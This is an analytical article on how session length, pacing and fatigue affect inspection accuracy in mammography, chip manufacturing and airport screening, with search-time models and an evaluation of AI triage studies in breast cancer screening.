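The 2024 English paper attributes part of the disagreement to the difference in the number of cancers in each programme, but it misplaces the decimal point in both detection rates, printing 42 per 1,000 women in Norway and 88 in England. Backmann and colleagues report 4.2 per 1,000 readings for Norway, and the English rate was 8.8 per 1,000 women in the trial and 8.2 in the later analysis. Women attend screening every three years in England and every two in Norway, so more cancers can develop between English appointments.

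### A stricter threshold and a shorter search

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues interpret their findings with the multiple-decision model, which Jeremy Wolfe and Michael Van Wert developed to explain why people miss rare targets. In this model, a reader picks out a suspicious spot and compares it with a decision threshold. If the spot does not meet the threshold, the reader moves on to another. The reader stops when further search no longer seems worthwhile, a point called the quitting threshold.

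Besides demanding more evidence for rare targets, as described earlier, people also give up on them sooner. If the same happens during a long run of mostly normal mammograms, reading time, recalls and detected cancers should all fall, while the reader's ability to tell cancer from normal tissue stays the same. Researchers measure that ability with d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false alarm rate)

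The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A stricter threshold lowers both terms and leaves d′ unchanged, but a tired reader who sees less clearly has a lower d′.

The Norwegian estimates fit a change of threshold well. At the 10th case, sensitivity was 88.6% and the false alarm rate among women without cancer was 5.2%, which gives a d′ of 2.83. At the 200th case, the rates were 84.8% and 3.8%, which gives a d′ of 2.80. If only the threshold had changed, sensitivity would have fallen to about 85.5%, so the stricter threshold accounts for roughly four fifths of the drop.

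A similar calculation works for England. If a reader with an assumed sensitivity of 80% and a false alarm rate of 4% becomes strict enough to cut false alarms to 2.6%, roughly what the fall in recalls implies, sensitivity drops to about 74%. This relative fall of 7% is close to the English estimate of 8%. The English team suggests that its readers recalled women so readily at first that a stricter threshold excluded only those with minimal signs of cancer. That may be true, but the two studies can be consistent without that explanation.

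The length of breaks also affected the threshold. After at least eight hours away, English readers initially recalled about 5% of women, compared with 4.7% when the analysis also included breaks as short as 20 minutes. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012) had already reported that seven readers at one centre made more recalls in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten.

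The model describes the change better than it explains it. Experienced readers already know that cancer is rare, and about 72% of runs of 40 women contain no cancer at the English rate, so such a run gives a reader little reason to revise expectations. It is also unclear why a 20-minute break would partly undo the revision. In the laboratory sessions in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, half the bone and chest images were abnormal, far more than in screening. If expectations were driving the change, readers should have become more willing to report findings, but in the longer sessions they reported fewer. Readers may simply start each session cautiously and become less cautious as it goes on, whatever the prevalence.

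In the Norwegian data, Backmann and colleagues estimated that faster reading accounted for only 17% of the fall in detected cancers, so a minimum time per mammogram would probably not prevent most of that fall.

Readers in Krupinski's fracture experiment became slower and worse at telling normal from abnormal, which neither a stricter threshold nor a shorter search explains. The screeners, by contrast, became faster and stricter. Someone who has read for two hours without a break may therefore need a different remedy from someone at the end of a long day.

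### When readers cannot set the pace

The English readers could look at a difficult mammogram for as long as they wanted and stop when they felt tired. A struggling reader may take a break after 60 cases, so decisions on the 200th case come disproportionately from people who felt able to continue. The check on session length covered recalls and reading time, but not cancer detection. The study therefore shows how readers perform in long sessions they choose, and they may perform worse in sessions a manager imposes.

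A quota can remove both freedoms, because if a reader must finish 200 cases by noon, every extra minute on a difficult case comes out of the others or out of a break. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* reports the largest decline where readers could not control the time per case. Chest CT images scrolled at a fixed speed, and sensitivity fell by 41 percentage points over 100 scans, while specificity (the share of normal cases called normal) rose by only 3. Sensitivity fell by 8 points over 100 chest X-rays and did not fall significantly in shorter sets of 27 or 50 mammograms.

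The fixed speed is a plausible cause, but the CT sessions also involved more images, and the experimenters used only a few case orders, so harder scans may have come late. Evidence from airport baggage screening also supports fixed speed as a cause, since screeners' detection declined over time mainly when their workload was high. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues name control over pace and breaks as possible reasons why they found no vigilance decrement.

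The result may not carry over to other examinations either. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* reports that the overall accuracy of readers of a shortened breast MRI, which has more images per case than a mammogram, tended to worsen when they read more than 50 scans in one batch. Backmann and colleagues cite a study in which 13 radiologists blinked more after 20 tomosynthesis examinations, or about 23 minutes by their estimate. Blinking is a sign of tired eyes and doesn't measure missed cancers, but it is a reason to test long sessions before adopting them for slower, more complex examinations.

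### Choosing shift lengths and breaks

There is little reason to require a break after a set number of cases in self-paced mammography. Backmann and colleagues suggest batches of about 60 to 70, but their estimates show a gradual decline with no sudden drop at that point. Stopping too often also means more session starts, when the recall rate is high.

By a rough estimate from the English figures, a reader who goes through 200 cases without a break would recall about 3.8% of the women on average. Splitting the same work into five runs of 40 would raise this to about 4.3%, or five or six more recalls per 1,000 women. If the estimated decline in detection is real, the reader would also find about one more cancer per 4,000 women with the shorter runs, although the confidence interval includes no gain. That is more than 20 extra recalls for each extra cancer, counted before the second reading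 and any arbitration.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts read several sessions in a row, up to 200 cases, if they wish. A department that makes 200 cases a target takes away that choice, so its readers no longer work under the conditions that produced the results behind the recommendation. It should leave spare time for difficult cases and let people stop early without falling behind. Hourly breaks are worth offering because they can reduce radiologists' eye strain, but Taylor-Phillips and Stinton note that nobody has robustly tested whether changing break schedules prevents errors in real reading rooms.

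The case for limiting shift length is stronger, at least for trainees at night. If the error rate doubles in the last two hours of a 12-hour shift, as in Ruutiainen's data, giving those hours to someone whose error rate is still at the earlier level would prevent one in seven major discrepancies. But covering the same hours with ten-hour shifts takes 20% more shifts. The benefit would be smaller if the body clock causes the increase, because the replacement would be working at the same early hour.

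A hospital can test whether errors late in a night shift come from hours worked or from the time of day by staggering start times. If some residents start at 8 p.m. and others at midnight, then at 6 a.m. the first group has worked ten hours and the second six. More errors in the first group would suggest that hours worked are the cause, provided that both groups read similar cases and had similar sleep beforehand. If the two groups have the same error rate at 6 a.m., and it is higher than the rate at midnight, that would suggest the time of day is the cause. The reviewers who check the readings should be rested and should not know who read which scan.

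Until such a test is available, rereading the last reports of the night is cheaper than a new rota. At the rates in Ruutiainen's study, the final two hours would account for a sixth of the reports to check but 29% of the major discrepancies. Rereading would not help a patient who had already been treated, so a doctor acting on an urgent scan at 6 a.m. would still need a way to get an immediate second opinion.

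## Inspection time in industry and how to calculate it

Factories can test the effect of pace more directly than hospitals because they can send the same faulty parts past the same inspectors at several speeds. Engineers have also developed a formula that uses costs and fault rates, instead of existing practice, to calculate how long an inspector should look at each item.

### Chip inspectors at five speeds

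In *Studies of Visual Inspection*, Schoonard, Gould and Miller (1973) tested nine experienced inspectors at IBM who used a microscope to look for faults on integrated-circuit chips. About 18% of the chips were faulty. At their normal pace of a few seconds per chip, the inspectors passed 23% of the faulty chips and rejected 2% of the good ones.

The same inspectors also worked at twice their normal speed and at three slower speeds. A dial showed them whether they were ahead of or behind the set pace. The hardest faults in the table are circuit features that touched when they should not have or were too narrow at one point.

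| Time per chip, relative to normal | Faulty chips passed | Chips with the hardest faults passed |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 29.6% | 86.4% |
| Normal | 23.2% | 56.0% |
| One and a half times | 16.5% | 46.0% |
| Double | 18.0% | 46.5% |
| Triple | 16.4% | 42.6% |

The share of faulty chips that inspectors passed changed by a factor of only 1.8 across a sixfold range of speed. Giving them 50% more time cut misses by 29%, but adding more than that brought no clear gain. The share of good chips they rejected did not change significantly, so a shift in their decision threshold is unlikely to explain the result.

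Hurrying reduced the detection of some faults far more than others. Inspectors found chips with too little edge clearance about as well at double speed as at normal speed, but they missed most of the hardest faults. A plant that tests its speed limit only with obvious faults could therefore wrongly conclude that a fast pace is safe.

Suppose inspectors normally spend four seconds on each chip. Allowing six seconds adds 33 minutes to the inspection of 1,000 chips and catches about 12 more of the 180 faulty ones. That is nearly three minutes of added work for each extra faulty chip found.

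Some of the remaining misses came from disagreements about the standard. The experimenters had marked 27 of the 990 chips as borderline beforehand, and leaving these out lowered the miss rate at normal speed to 16.5%. Inspectors also misapplied a rule about how much solder could be missing from a small bump, judging by diameter when the rule referred to volume. A bump with 80% of the proper diameter has only about half the proper volume, so it can look acceptable when it is not. Clearer instructions would probably help more with such faults than more inspection time.

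A second look by the same person might not help much either. When inspectors saw the same chips again at the same speed, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. If their errors on the two looks had been independent, their answers would have matched only about 90% of the time. Their misses were much more repeatable than those in the letter experiment described earlier, where a second look could recover most of the missed targets.

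### Fast people and hurried people

In a smaller experiment with slides of chips, Schoonard and colleagues found that the most accurate inspectors were also the fastest. The two inspectors with the fewest errors averaged 2.6 seconds and about nine eye fixations per chip, compared with 4.0 seconds and about 15 fixations for the two with the most errors. Only five inspectors had usable data, but slower inspectors were not more accurate in Thackray's simulated aircraft inspections either, which showed no relationship between speed and accuracy (Flight Safety Foundation, 1996).

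These comparisons do not conflict with the five-speed test, because they are between people, whereas the test compared each inspector with herself. The IBM results support the earlier advice to compare each radiologist's pace with their own usual pace.

Hurrying also affects the inspection of products other than chips. Colin Drury, an engineer who studied inspection, examined seven studies in *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* (1973) and found similar results whatever the product. In an experiment with simulated baggage X-rays, people told to work fast made fewer and shorter pauses with their eyes than people told to be accurate, and they more often failed to look at the threat at all. The extra misses came mostly from this shorter search, because people who looked straight at the threat were about as likely to detect it under either instruction.

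Even so, time explains only part of inspection error. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015), Judi See had 82 inspectors look for eight types of defect in 140 parts of the kind used in nuclear weapons. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly above an industry average of 80%, but also 35% of the good ones. At those rates, if 1% of parts were defective, inspectors checking 1,000 parts would correctly reject eight or nine and wrongly reject nearly 350. Basing further inspections on the inspectors' confidence did not solve the problem efficiently.

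Other changes can improve accuracy without slowing anyone down. In *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density* (1973), after twelve weeks a factory began giving inspectors their results sooner, and the share of faults they missed fell by half. The IBM inspectors improved less with three times their normal time, although the products and faults differed. *The speed—accuracy trade-off in industry* (1994) argues that a person working within a fixed system must trade speed for accuracy, but that changing the system can improve both.

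### Twenty minutes or an hour at the airport

Many airports add stored images of weapons or bombs to some of the X-ray images of bags that screeners check. Software records whether the screener finds each one, which gives airports a continuous count of misses, at least for the inserted threats.

In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) used these records to test whether screeners could work longer than the 20 minutes that European rules allow. For four months, 22 screeners at an international airport worked sessions of up to 60 minutes and could stop early if they felt tired. Another 19 kept to sessions of about 20 minutes. The first group detected 85.5% of the inserted threats and the second 85.7%.

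With so few screeners, the true difference could be about four percentage points in either direction. The longer sessions also averaged only 35 minutes, so the study did not compare 20 minutes with a full hour. Screeners who answered a survey said the ideal session was about 32 minutes and that continuing became hard after about 39. The study supports letting screeners continue for 30 or 40 minutes if they wish, but it provides less evidence about requiring them to work for 60.

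Within the longer sessions, detection fell over time only when screeners handled many images per minute. Meuter and Lacherez, cited by Buser and colleagues, had found the same at another airport. Above 5.4 images per minute, detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, but it held steady at lower rates.

Images per minute is an imperfect measure of pressure because it depends on both how fast bags arrive and how fast the screener chooses to decide. Screeners in the longer sessions handled roughly seven images per minute and averaged 3.6 seconds per decision, so they spent less than half of each minute inspecting. A radiologist with a full worklist has no gaps between cases unless they choose to pause.

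Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, analysed 642,035 images with inserted threats seen by 1,482 screeners. Detection fell slightly during sessions of up to 25 minutes, and faster at high workloads. By a rough calculation from their model, one standard deviation more time on task lowered detection by about 0.3 percentage points. A screener one standard deviation below average in skill would detect about 80% of threats, compared with 87% for the average screener. At this airport, training and selection would probably improve detection more than shortening a 20-minute session.

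Screeners also detected 1.1 percentage points more threats when they worked in a quiet room instead of beside the passenger queue. They spent about 0.6 seconds longer there on threats they missed but less time on those they found, so a slower pace cannot fully explain the improvement. Noise or pressure from waiting passengers may also matter.

### Late in the shift in real workplaces

Much of the evidence on long inspection sessions comes from laboratories. *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task* (Ghylin, Drury et al., 2007) also reviews tests with working inspectors, which had mixed results.

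| Work | Period studied | Change in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Eddy-current testing for cracks, with breaks when the inspector chose | 4 hours | None significant |
| Eddy-current testing, in 30-minute or 90-minute periods | 6 days | No difference between periods |
| Searching for cracks with fluorescent dye | 1 or 2 hours | Fell |
| Checking chicken carcasses on a processing line | More than an hour | Rose at first, then slowly fell below the starting level |
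| Spotting weeds from a helicopter | Half a day | Almost half as high in the afternoon as in the morning |

Laboratory tests do not always exaggerate the decline in detection. When researchers repeated the dye test in a laboratory with people who had industrial experience, detection did not change significantly. Eddy-current testing showed the opposite pattern, with small declines in simulations and none in the field.

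Most of these tests lasted two hours or less, and time of day could explain the helicopter result as well as fatigue could. The IBM inspectors showed no change in accuracy within half-day sessions. In Thackray's simulation of a day shift, errors rose within each session and from the first session to the second, but his participants were not inspecting real aircraft.

Airports have better data on whole shifts. In *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance*, Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues compared night, early-morning and standard morning shifts worked by 1,437 screeners. Detection of inserted threats did not differ significantly between shifts, though false alarms were slightly more common on the night and early-morning shifts. Screeners changed tasks after about 20 minutes, so the result does not show how someone would perform after inspecting continuously all night.

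Ghylin and colleagues had 66 airport screeners search simulated images for four hours without breaks. Detection was significantly lower in the third and fourth hours than in the first. False alarms also fell, and the screeners' ability to distinguish threats from harmless items did not change. Their response times suggested that they spent less time searching each image but took as long as before to recognise a real threat once they reached it.

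The evidence from real plants is too limited to set a standard allowance for the last hours of a factory shift. A plant that adds known faults to its line can measure how detection changes over the shift by spreading those faults evenly through it.

### The search model

The standard model starts from an inspector who looks around an item at random. Suppose the inspector can see a fault from only one in 80 of the places where the eyes might stop. Each stop then has a one in 80 chance of finding it. At four stops a second, 80 stops take 20 seconds, and the chance of missing the fault on all of them is (79/80)⁸⁰, or about 37%. For any search time t, a close approximation is

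chance of finding the fault by time t = 1 − exp(−t/T)

T is the mean search time, the average time the inspector would need to find the fault if they never gave up. In this example it is 20 seconds. In each further 20 seconds, the inspector finds 63% of the faults they have not yet found, so they find fewer each time.

A systematic inspector visits each of the 80 places once. If the fault is equally likely to be in any of them, the chance of finding it rises in a straight line to 100% after 20 seconds. *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* (1995) treats random search as the lower bound on performance and systematic search as the upper bound.

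Neither version allows for an inspector who looks at a fault and wrongly accepts it. Multiplying the chance of finding the fault by the chance of judging it correctly accounts for this error and caps the chance of detection below 100%. The table uses a cap of 85%.

| Search time | Random search | Systematic search | Random search with a ceiling of 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 39% | 50% | 33% |
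| 20 seconds | 63% | 100% | 54% |
| 40 seconds | 86% | 100% | 73% |
| 60 seconds | 95% | 100% | 81% |

With the ceiling, inspectors find at most 85% of faults, however long they search. If they find 81% at 60 seconds, a manager cannot raise that to 90% by giving them more time.

The version with a ceiling fits the overall IBM results fairly well. With a ceiling of 83% and a T of 28% of the normal inspection time, it comes within four percentage points of the detection rate at every speed. It does not fit the results for the hardest faults. In the random model, doubling the inspection time can at most double the detection rate, but inspectors detected 14% of these faults at double speed and 44% at normal speed, more than three times as many.

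One likely reason is that inspectors spent part of the time on each chip on tasks other than searching, such as moving it under the microscope. If that takes one second, inspectors have three seconds to search when given four, but only one when given two. Anyone using the model should measure this handling time separately and subtract it before estimating T. Inspectors in a hurry may also have concentrated on the easier faults.

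*The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* reports that the combined model of search and decision correlated above 0.8 with observed detections and false alarms in 10 of 11 data sets. This is encouraging, but almost any rising curve would correlate well with detection rates that rise with time, so the correlations do not show that the model can be used to set the right inspection time for a new product.

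#### Measuring T

A plant can measure T by stopping inspectors after different fixed times and counting the faults they have found. It can also let them search until they find each fault and record how long they take. *Measurement of the speed accuracy operating characteristic for visual search* (Drury and Forsman, 1996) compared these methods with twelve practised people on a computer task. The results differed significantly in only one of 15 comparisons, and the second method needed fewer test items and less time.

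The median search time gives a quick estimate of T, because in the random model an inspector finds half the faults by 0.69T. If inspectors find half of a set of test faults within 14 seconds of searching, T is about 20 seconds. The calculation must include faults nobody found in the time allowed, because averaging only the successful searches would make the estimate of T too short and the resulting time budget too tight.

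### What a machine-set pace costs

Inspection is machine-paced when a belt or feeder sets how long each item stays in view, and self-paced when the inspector does. *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks* (Embrey, 1976) lists the type and rate of pacing among the factors that affect whether an inspector notices a defect.

The search model gives a rough idea of the disadvantage. Suppose half the parts on a line are simple, with a T of 10 seconds, half are complicated, with a T of 30 seconds, and both kinds are equally likely to be faulty.

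| | Belt allows 40 seconds for every part | Inspector divides the same total time |
|---|---|---|
| Time on a simple part | 40 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Faults found in simple parts | 98% | 94% |
| Time on a complicated part | 40 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Faults found in complicated parts | 74% | 82% |
| Faults found overall | 86% | 88% |

An inspector who can shift time from simple parts to complicated ones misses about a sixth fewer faults in the same hours of work. This figure assumes the best possible division of time, which a real inspector would not hit exactly. Self-paced inspectors can also lose the advantage by rushing every part to finish early.

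On a moving belt, marking or removing a faulty part also takes time away from inspecting the next one. A small buffer of waiting parts would let the inspector catch up without slowing the line's average rate.

### When to stop looking

More searching always finds a little more in the random model, so the best time depends on what a find is worth. Let p be the prevalence, V the value of finding a fault and c the cost of a second of inspection. Searching each item for t seconds has a net value of

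pV × [1 − exp(−t/T)] − ct

Another second of searching adds pV/T × exp(−t/T) to the expected finds and costs c. The inspector should stop when the two are equal, which gives the best stopping time:

t* = T ln(pV/(cT))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If pV is no larger than cT, even the first second of inspection costs more than it is worth, so the best inspection time is zero.

Suppose an inspector costs $36 an hour, so c is one cent a second. T is 20 seconds, 2% of parts are faulty (p), and finding a faulty part saves the company $100 (V). Then pV is $2.00 and cT is $0.20. Their ratio is 10, so the best stopping time is 20 × ln 10, or 46 seconds, and the inspector finds 90% of the faults.

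If prevalence halves to 1%, the ratio falls to 5 and the best time to 32 seconds. Halving p shortens the best time by 0.69T, about 14 seconds here, as long as the result stays above zero.

| Prevalence | Best stopping time | Faults found | Faults missed per 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 60 seconds | 95% | 2 |
| 2% | 46 seconds | 90% | 2 |
| 1% | 32 seconds | 80% | 2 |
| 0.5% | 18 seconds | 60% | 2 |
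| 0.2% | 0 seconds | 0% | 2 |

The last column is constant because the formula always ends inspection when the expected number of misses per part has fallen to cT/V. As quality improves, the inspector finds a smaller share of the faults, but the customer receives the same number. In the 1973 factory study of feedback, inspectors also detected a smaller share of faults when fewer parts were faulty, and the analysis suggested that they were trying to keep the percentage of faulty parts leaving the plant constant. They may not have been weighing costs, since a stricter decision threshold for rare faults would also lower detection.

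The formula assumes that the inspector spends the full time on every part. An inspector can actually reject a part as soon as they find a fault, but stopping early has little effect on the answer when faults are rare. In the example with 2% prevalence, it changes the answer by less than half a second.

A ceiling of 85% shortens the best time only from 46 to 43 seconds. A tenfold increase in V lengthens it to 92 seconds. False alarms can shorten the best time considerably, and See and colleagues note that too much inspection time leads to more of them. If inspectors raise one false alarm for every 2,000 seconds of searching, and each costs $20 to resolve, false alarms add one cent to the cost of each second. This doubles c and shortens the best time to 32 seconds.

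As T increases, the best time first lengthens and then shortens. With the other numbers unchanged, raising T from 20 to 60 seconds lengthens the best time from 46 to 72 seconds. The best time peaks when T is about 74 seconds and falls to zero when T is 200 seconds. The formula therefore allots no time to faults that take too long to find, however serious they are to the person who receives the part.

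### The test on circuit boards

In systematic search, the best inspection time changes in steps of one complete scan. Suppose a scan takes 20 seconds and finds 80% of the faults still present. With the same costs and 2% prevalence, the first scan is worth $1.60 and the second $0.32, both more than the $0.20 cost of a scan. A third would be worth about $0.06, so the inspector should stop after two. At 1% prevalence, a second scan is worth $0.16, so one scan is enough. Two scans are best at prevalences between 1.25% and 6.25%.

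Drury and Chi (1995), in *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, had ten students inspect printed circuit boards under different fault rates and costs. The students searched systematically and stopped after one or two complete scans, which Drury and Chi judged optimal in their economic model. When students searched for a single kind of fault, only the type of fault affected their stopping time.

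This supports the systematic version of the model more than the logarithmic formula, which predicts that every change in prevalence or cost changes the stopping time. But the students may simply have got into the habit of scanning each board once or twice and paid little attention to the costs. Stopping at the end of a scan can be optimal over a wide range of costs, even if nobody calculates it.

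The students differed more when there were two kinds of fault. Four looked for the easy kind first and then the difficult one, while six looked for both together. A single T for all inspectors would miss this difference. In *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance*, ten people searched and then judged what they found, and showed only some aspects of optimal behaviour. A plant can use the formula to set a time, but its inspectors may not choose that time on their own.

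### Applying the model to radiology

The model fits best when a radiologist searches for one kind of small target, such as a lung nodule. In that case, it accounts for the steep early rise in detection, the levelling off, and the share of findings that readers look at but dismiss.

It describes the first glance poorly. In the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, observers detected 70% of obvious lung cancers in a quarter of a second. To match that result, T would have to be about a fifth of a second, which is too short for any search from place to place.

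An expert who knows where disease tends to occur can also do better than systematic search. In the lung CT study described earlier, the 26% of the tissue that radiologists searched contained 75% of the nodules, whereas the systematic search model would predict only 26%. A T measured on trainees would therefore be a poor guide to how much time a specialist needs.

A factory inspector who finds one serious fault can reject the part and move on, but a radiologist has to keep searching, because a patient with an obvious tumour may also have a blood clot. The formula covers only search time, so measuring, comparing with older scans and reporting need their own time allowance.

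T, p and V also differ between findings. A large bleed in the brain is quick to find and urgent, whereas a small nodule takes longer to find and is usually less urgent. A department could calculate a time for each important finding and use the longest. Adding the times together would overstate the total, because one pass through a scan serves several searches at once.

Radiologists who set their own pace resemble the inspector who divides the time between simple and complicated parts, so a fixed time per case would take away some of that advantage. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that mammography readers' motivation to reduce illness may also help them stay alert.

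V is the hardest number to supply. If one planner values an early cancer diagnosis at $50,000 and another at $500,000, their best stopping times differ by 2.3T, or 46 seconds when T is 20 seconds. The formula also gives less time, and a lower chance of detection, to patients in queues with few abnormal scans. In the worked example, halving prevalence lowers the chance of finding the same fault from 90% to 80%. A factory can accept that if the number of faulty parts reaching customers stays the same. A hospital would have to justify it to the patients in the low-prevalence queue, for whom a missed cancer is just as serious. It could instead choose a detection rate and calculate the time from that. For 90% detection with no ceiling, the search time is 2.3T whatever the prevalence.

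## How AI triage changes the cases left to read

An average time per case is a sound basis for staffing only while the mix of cases stays the same. AI triage changes the mix by separating cases that look normal from those that look suspicious. How this changes the work left for people depends on what the hospital does with each group.

### Forms of triage

| Form of triage | Cases people read | Difficulty | Prevalence |
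|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious cases move up the worklist | All, in a new order | Same overall | Same overall, but high at the top of the list and low further down |
| Software labels some cases normal | All | Same overall, but most labelled cases are easy | Very low among labelled cases, higher among the rest |
| Software replaces one of two readers | All, once instead of twice | Same | Same |
| Only suspicious cases get a second reader | All once, a few twice | Same for the first reader, harder for the second | Same for the first reader, higher for the second |
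| Software removes cases that look normal | Only the rest | Harder | Higher |

AI triage that only reorders the reading list changes the remaining cases the least. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied 117,063 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. At eight sites, an American hospital system had introduced software that moved a scan to the top of the list when it detected a clot. The other scans stayed in their existing order.

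The total number of these scans rose by 16%, while the monthly number per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4. The paper describes this as a gain in productivity. But if both figures cover the same period, about 40% fewer radiologists must have read these scans in a typical month. That is a change in the rota, and doesn't necessarily mean anyone read faster. Ten scans a month is also a small part of a radiologist's work.

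The average time from order to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours. That includes waiting for the scan and in the queue, so it is a poor measure of reading time. For scans with a clot, the average rose from 3.2 to 3.6 hours, even though the software was meant to speed up these scans. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists spent longer reviewing flagged scans, but longer reading alone is unlikely to explain an extra 24 minutes.

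When software replaces one of two readers, the remaining person sees the same cases as before, so the average reading time need not change. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and AI found 4% more breast cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) mentions a British trial in which the same arrangement matched standard double reading with 46% less human reading. The saving was probably below 50% because people still had to settle disagreements between the reader and the software.

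Removing cases from human reading saves the most reading time but has the weakest evidence. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study that applied AI to 30,724 past tomosynthesis examinations. If radiologists had read only the high-risk ones, human reading would have fallen by about 70%, and 2.7% of the cancers found at screening would have been missed. Dropping every second reading saves at most half of the readings, so a 70% reduction means that nobody would read some women's images. The study can't show how radiologists would perform on a queue of only high-risk examinations, because they originally read these mixed in with all the others.

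### Reading times in the German study

The best figures on reading time after triage come from PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The software labelled 56.7% of examinations normal, but radiologists still read all of these. The 1.5% with the most suspicious scores had a "safety net". If a radiologist called one of them normal, an alert marked the suspicious spot and prompted a second look. Vara, which makes the software, employs some of the paper's authors and monitored the system during the study.

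Radiologists took a median of 16 seconds on examinations labelled normal, 30 seconds on unclassified ones, and 99 seconds on safety-net examinations. The means were longer, at 39 seconds for examinations labelled normal and 67 seconds for all the others, because some readings took far longer than usual. The average examination therefore took

0.567 × 39 + 0.433 × 67 = 22.1 + 29.0 ≈ 51 seconds

If nobody read the examinations labelled normal, each reader would save 22.1 of every 51.1 seconds, or 43%. Eisemann and colleagues call this a 56.7% reduction in workload because they count examinations rather than reading time. Their paper also contains a figure of 43%, but it compares the average time for an examination labelled normal with the average for the others, and is close to the 43% saving only by coincidence.

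For 1,000 examinations, one reader would need 14.2 hours before the removal and 8.1 hours after it. A manager who expected reading time to fall in proportion to the number of examinations would plan for only 6.1 hours. The average remaining examination takes 67 seconds, 31% longer than the old average, so a quota based on the old average would be too high.

The calculated saving depends more on how many examinations the software labels normal than on the few very long readings. Using the medians of 16 and 30 seconds, which very long readings barely affect, gives a saving of about 41%. In the part of the study where radiologists used the AI, the software labelled 59.4% of examinations normal, which gives a saving of 46%.

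The saving compared with reading before AI is less certain, because PRAIM could record times only in the AI viewer, where seeing the label may already have made radiologists faster. If examinations labelled normal had taken 50 seconds without the label, removing them would save about half of the original reading time. In the paper's model, removing them would also reduce the number of consensus conferences, where radiologists discuss suspicious examinations together, by 19%. The reading times above do not include these conferences.

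#### Where the cancers were

PRAIM also shows that triage divides the cancers unevenly. The figures below cover the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer. The last row assumes that every examination took the average time for its group.

| | Labelled normal | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 154,891 | 105,848 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 1,659 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 0.13 | 15.7 |
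| One reader's time per cancer found | 84 hours | 71 minutes |

The last row strongly supports moving time from the first queue to the second. But the 20 cancers are only those that radiologists found in examinations already labelled normal, and they read half of those examinations in 16 seconds or less. The number they missed is unknown until later cancers appear.

The control group, in which neither radiologist used the AI viewer, gives some reason to suspect that radiologists in the AI group missed cancers. The software also scored the control group's examinations in the background, and radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 that it labelled normal. At that rate, they would have found 36 cancers among the examinations labelled normal in the AI group, instead of 20.

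A gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Radiologists also chose the viewer for each examination, so the groups were not random. Some used the AI viewer for examinations labelled normal and then switched to their usual viewer, which had better tools for suspicious cases. If they also switched when an examination labelled normal looked doubtful, more of these cancers would end up in the control group.

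Even if the label did cause 16 misses, the safety net more than made up for them. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. At 99 seconds per alert, that is about 18 minutes of reading for each cancer. According to the paper, these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

After adjusting for the choice of viewer, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. The recall rate was about the same. They then modelled what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. They left the radiologists' decisions on the remaining examinations unchanged, which meant assuming that people would read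 a queue of harder cases as well as a mixed one.

### What the Swedish trial counted

MASAI, a Swedish trial, is stronger evidence than PRAIM because it assigned women at random. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that software gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. The Swedish Cancer Society and public bodies funded the trial.

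Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed the women for at least two years and report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers in each group.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
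| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The widely quoted 44% reduction in workload refers to the number of readings, and the paper does not report how long they took. The counts seem to include two extra readings for each consensus meeting, where two radiologists discuss a difficult case. A meeting probably takes longer than two ordinary readings, and the AI group had slightly more meetings (2,023 compared with 1,958).

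Suppose, as an invented example, that high-risk examinations take 100 seconds to read and all others take 47. Excluding consensus meetings, MASAI's method would cut the number of readings by 46% and reading time by 43%. The gap is small because at least one person still reads every examination. But MASAI's readers also had to turn on the AI marks at the end of a case and check them. If that added ten seconds to every reading, the reduction in reading time would fall to 32%.

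#### How good the final result is

The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI, so the trial met its main goal, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

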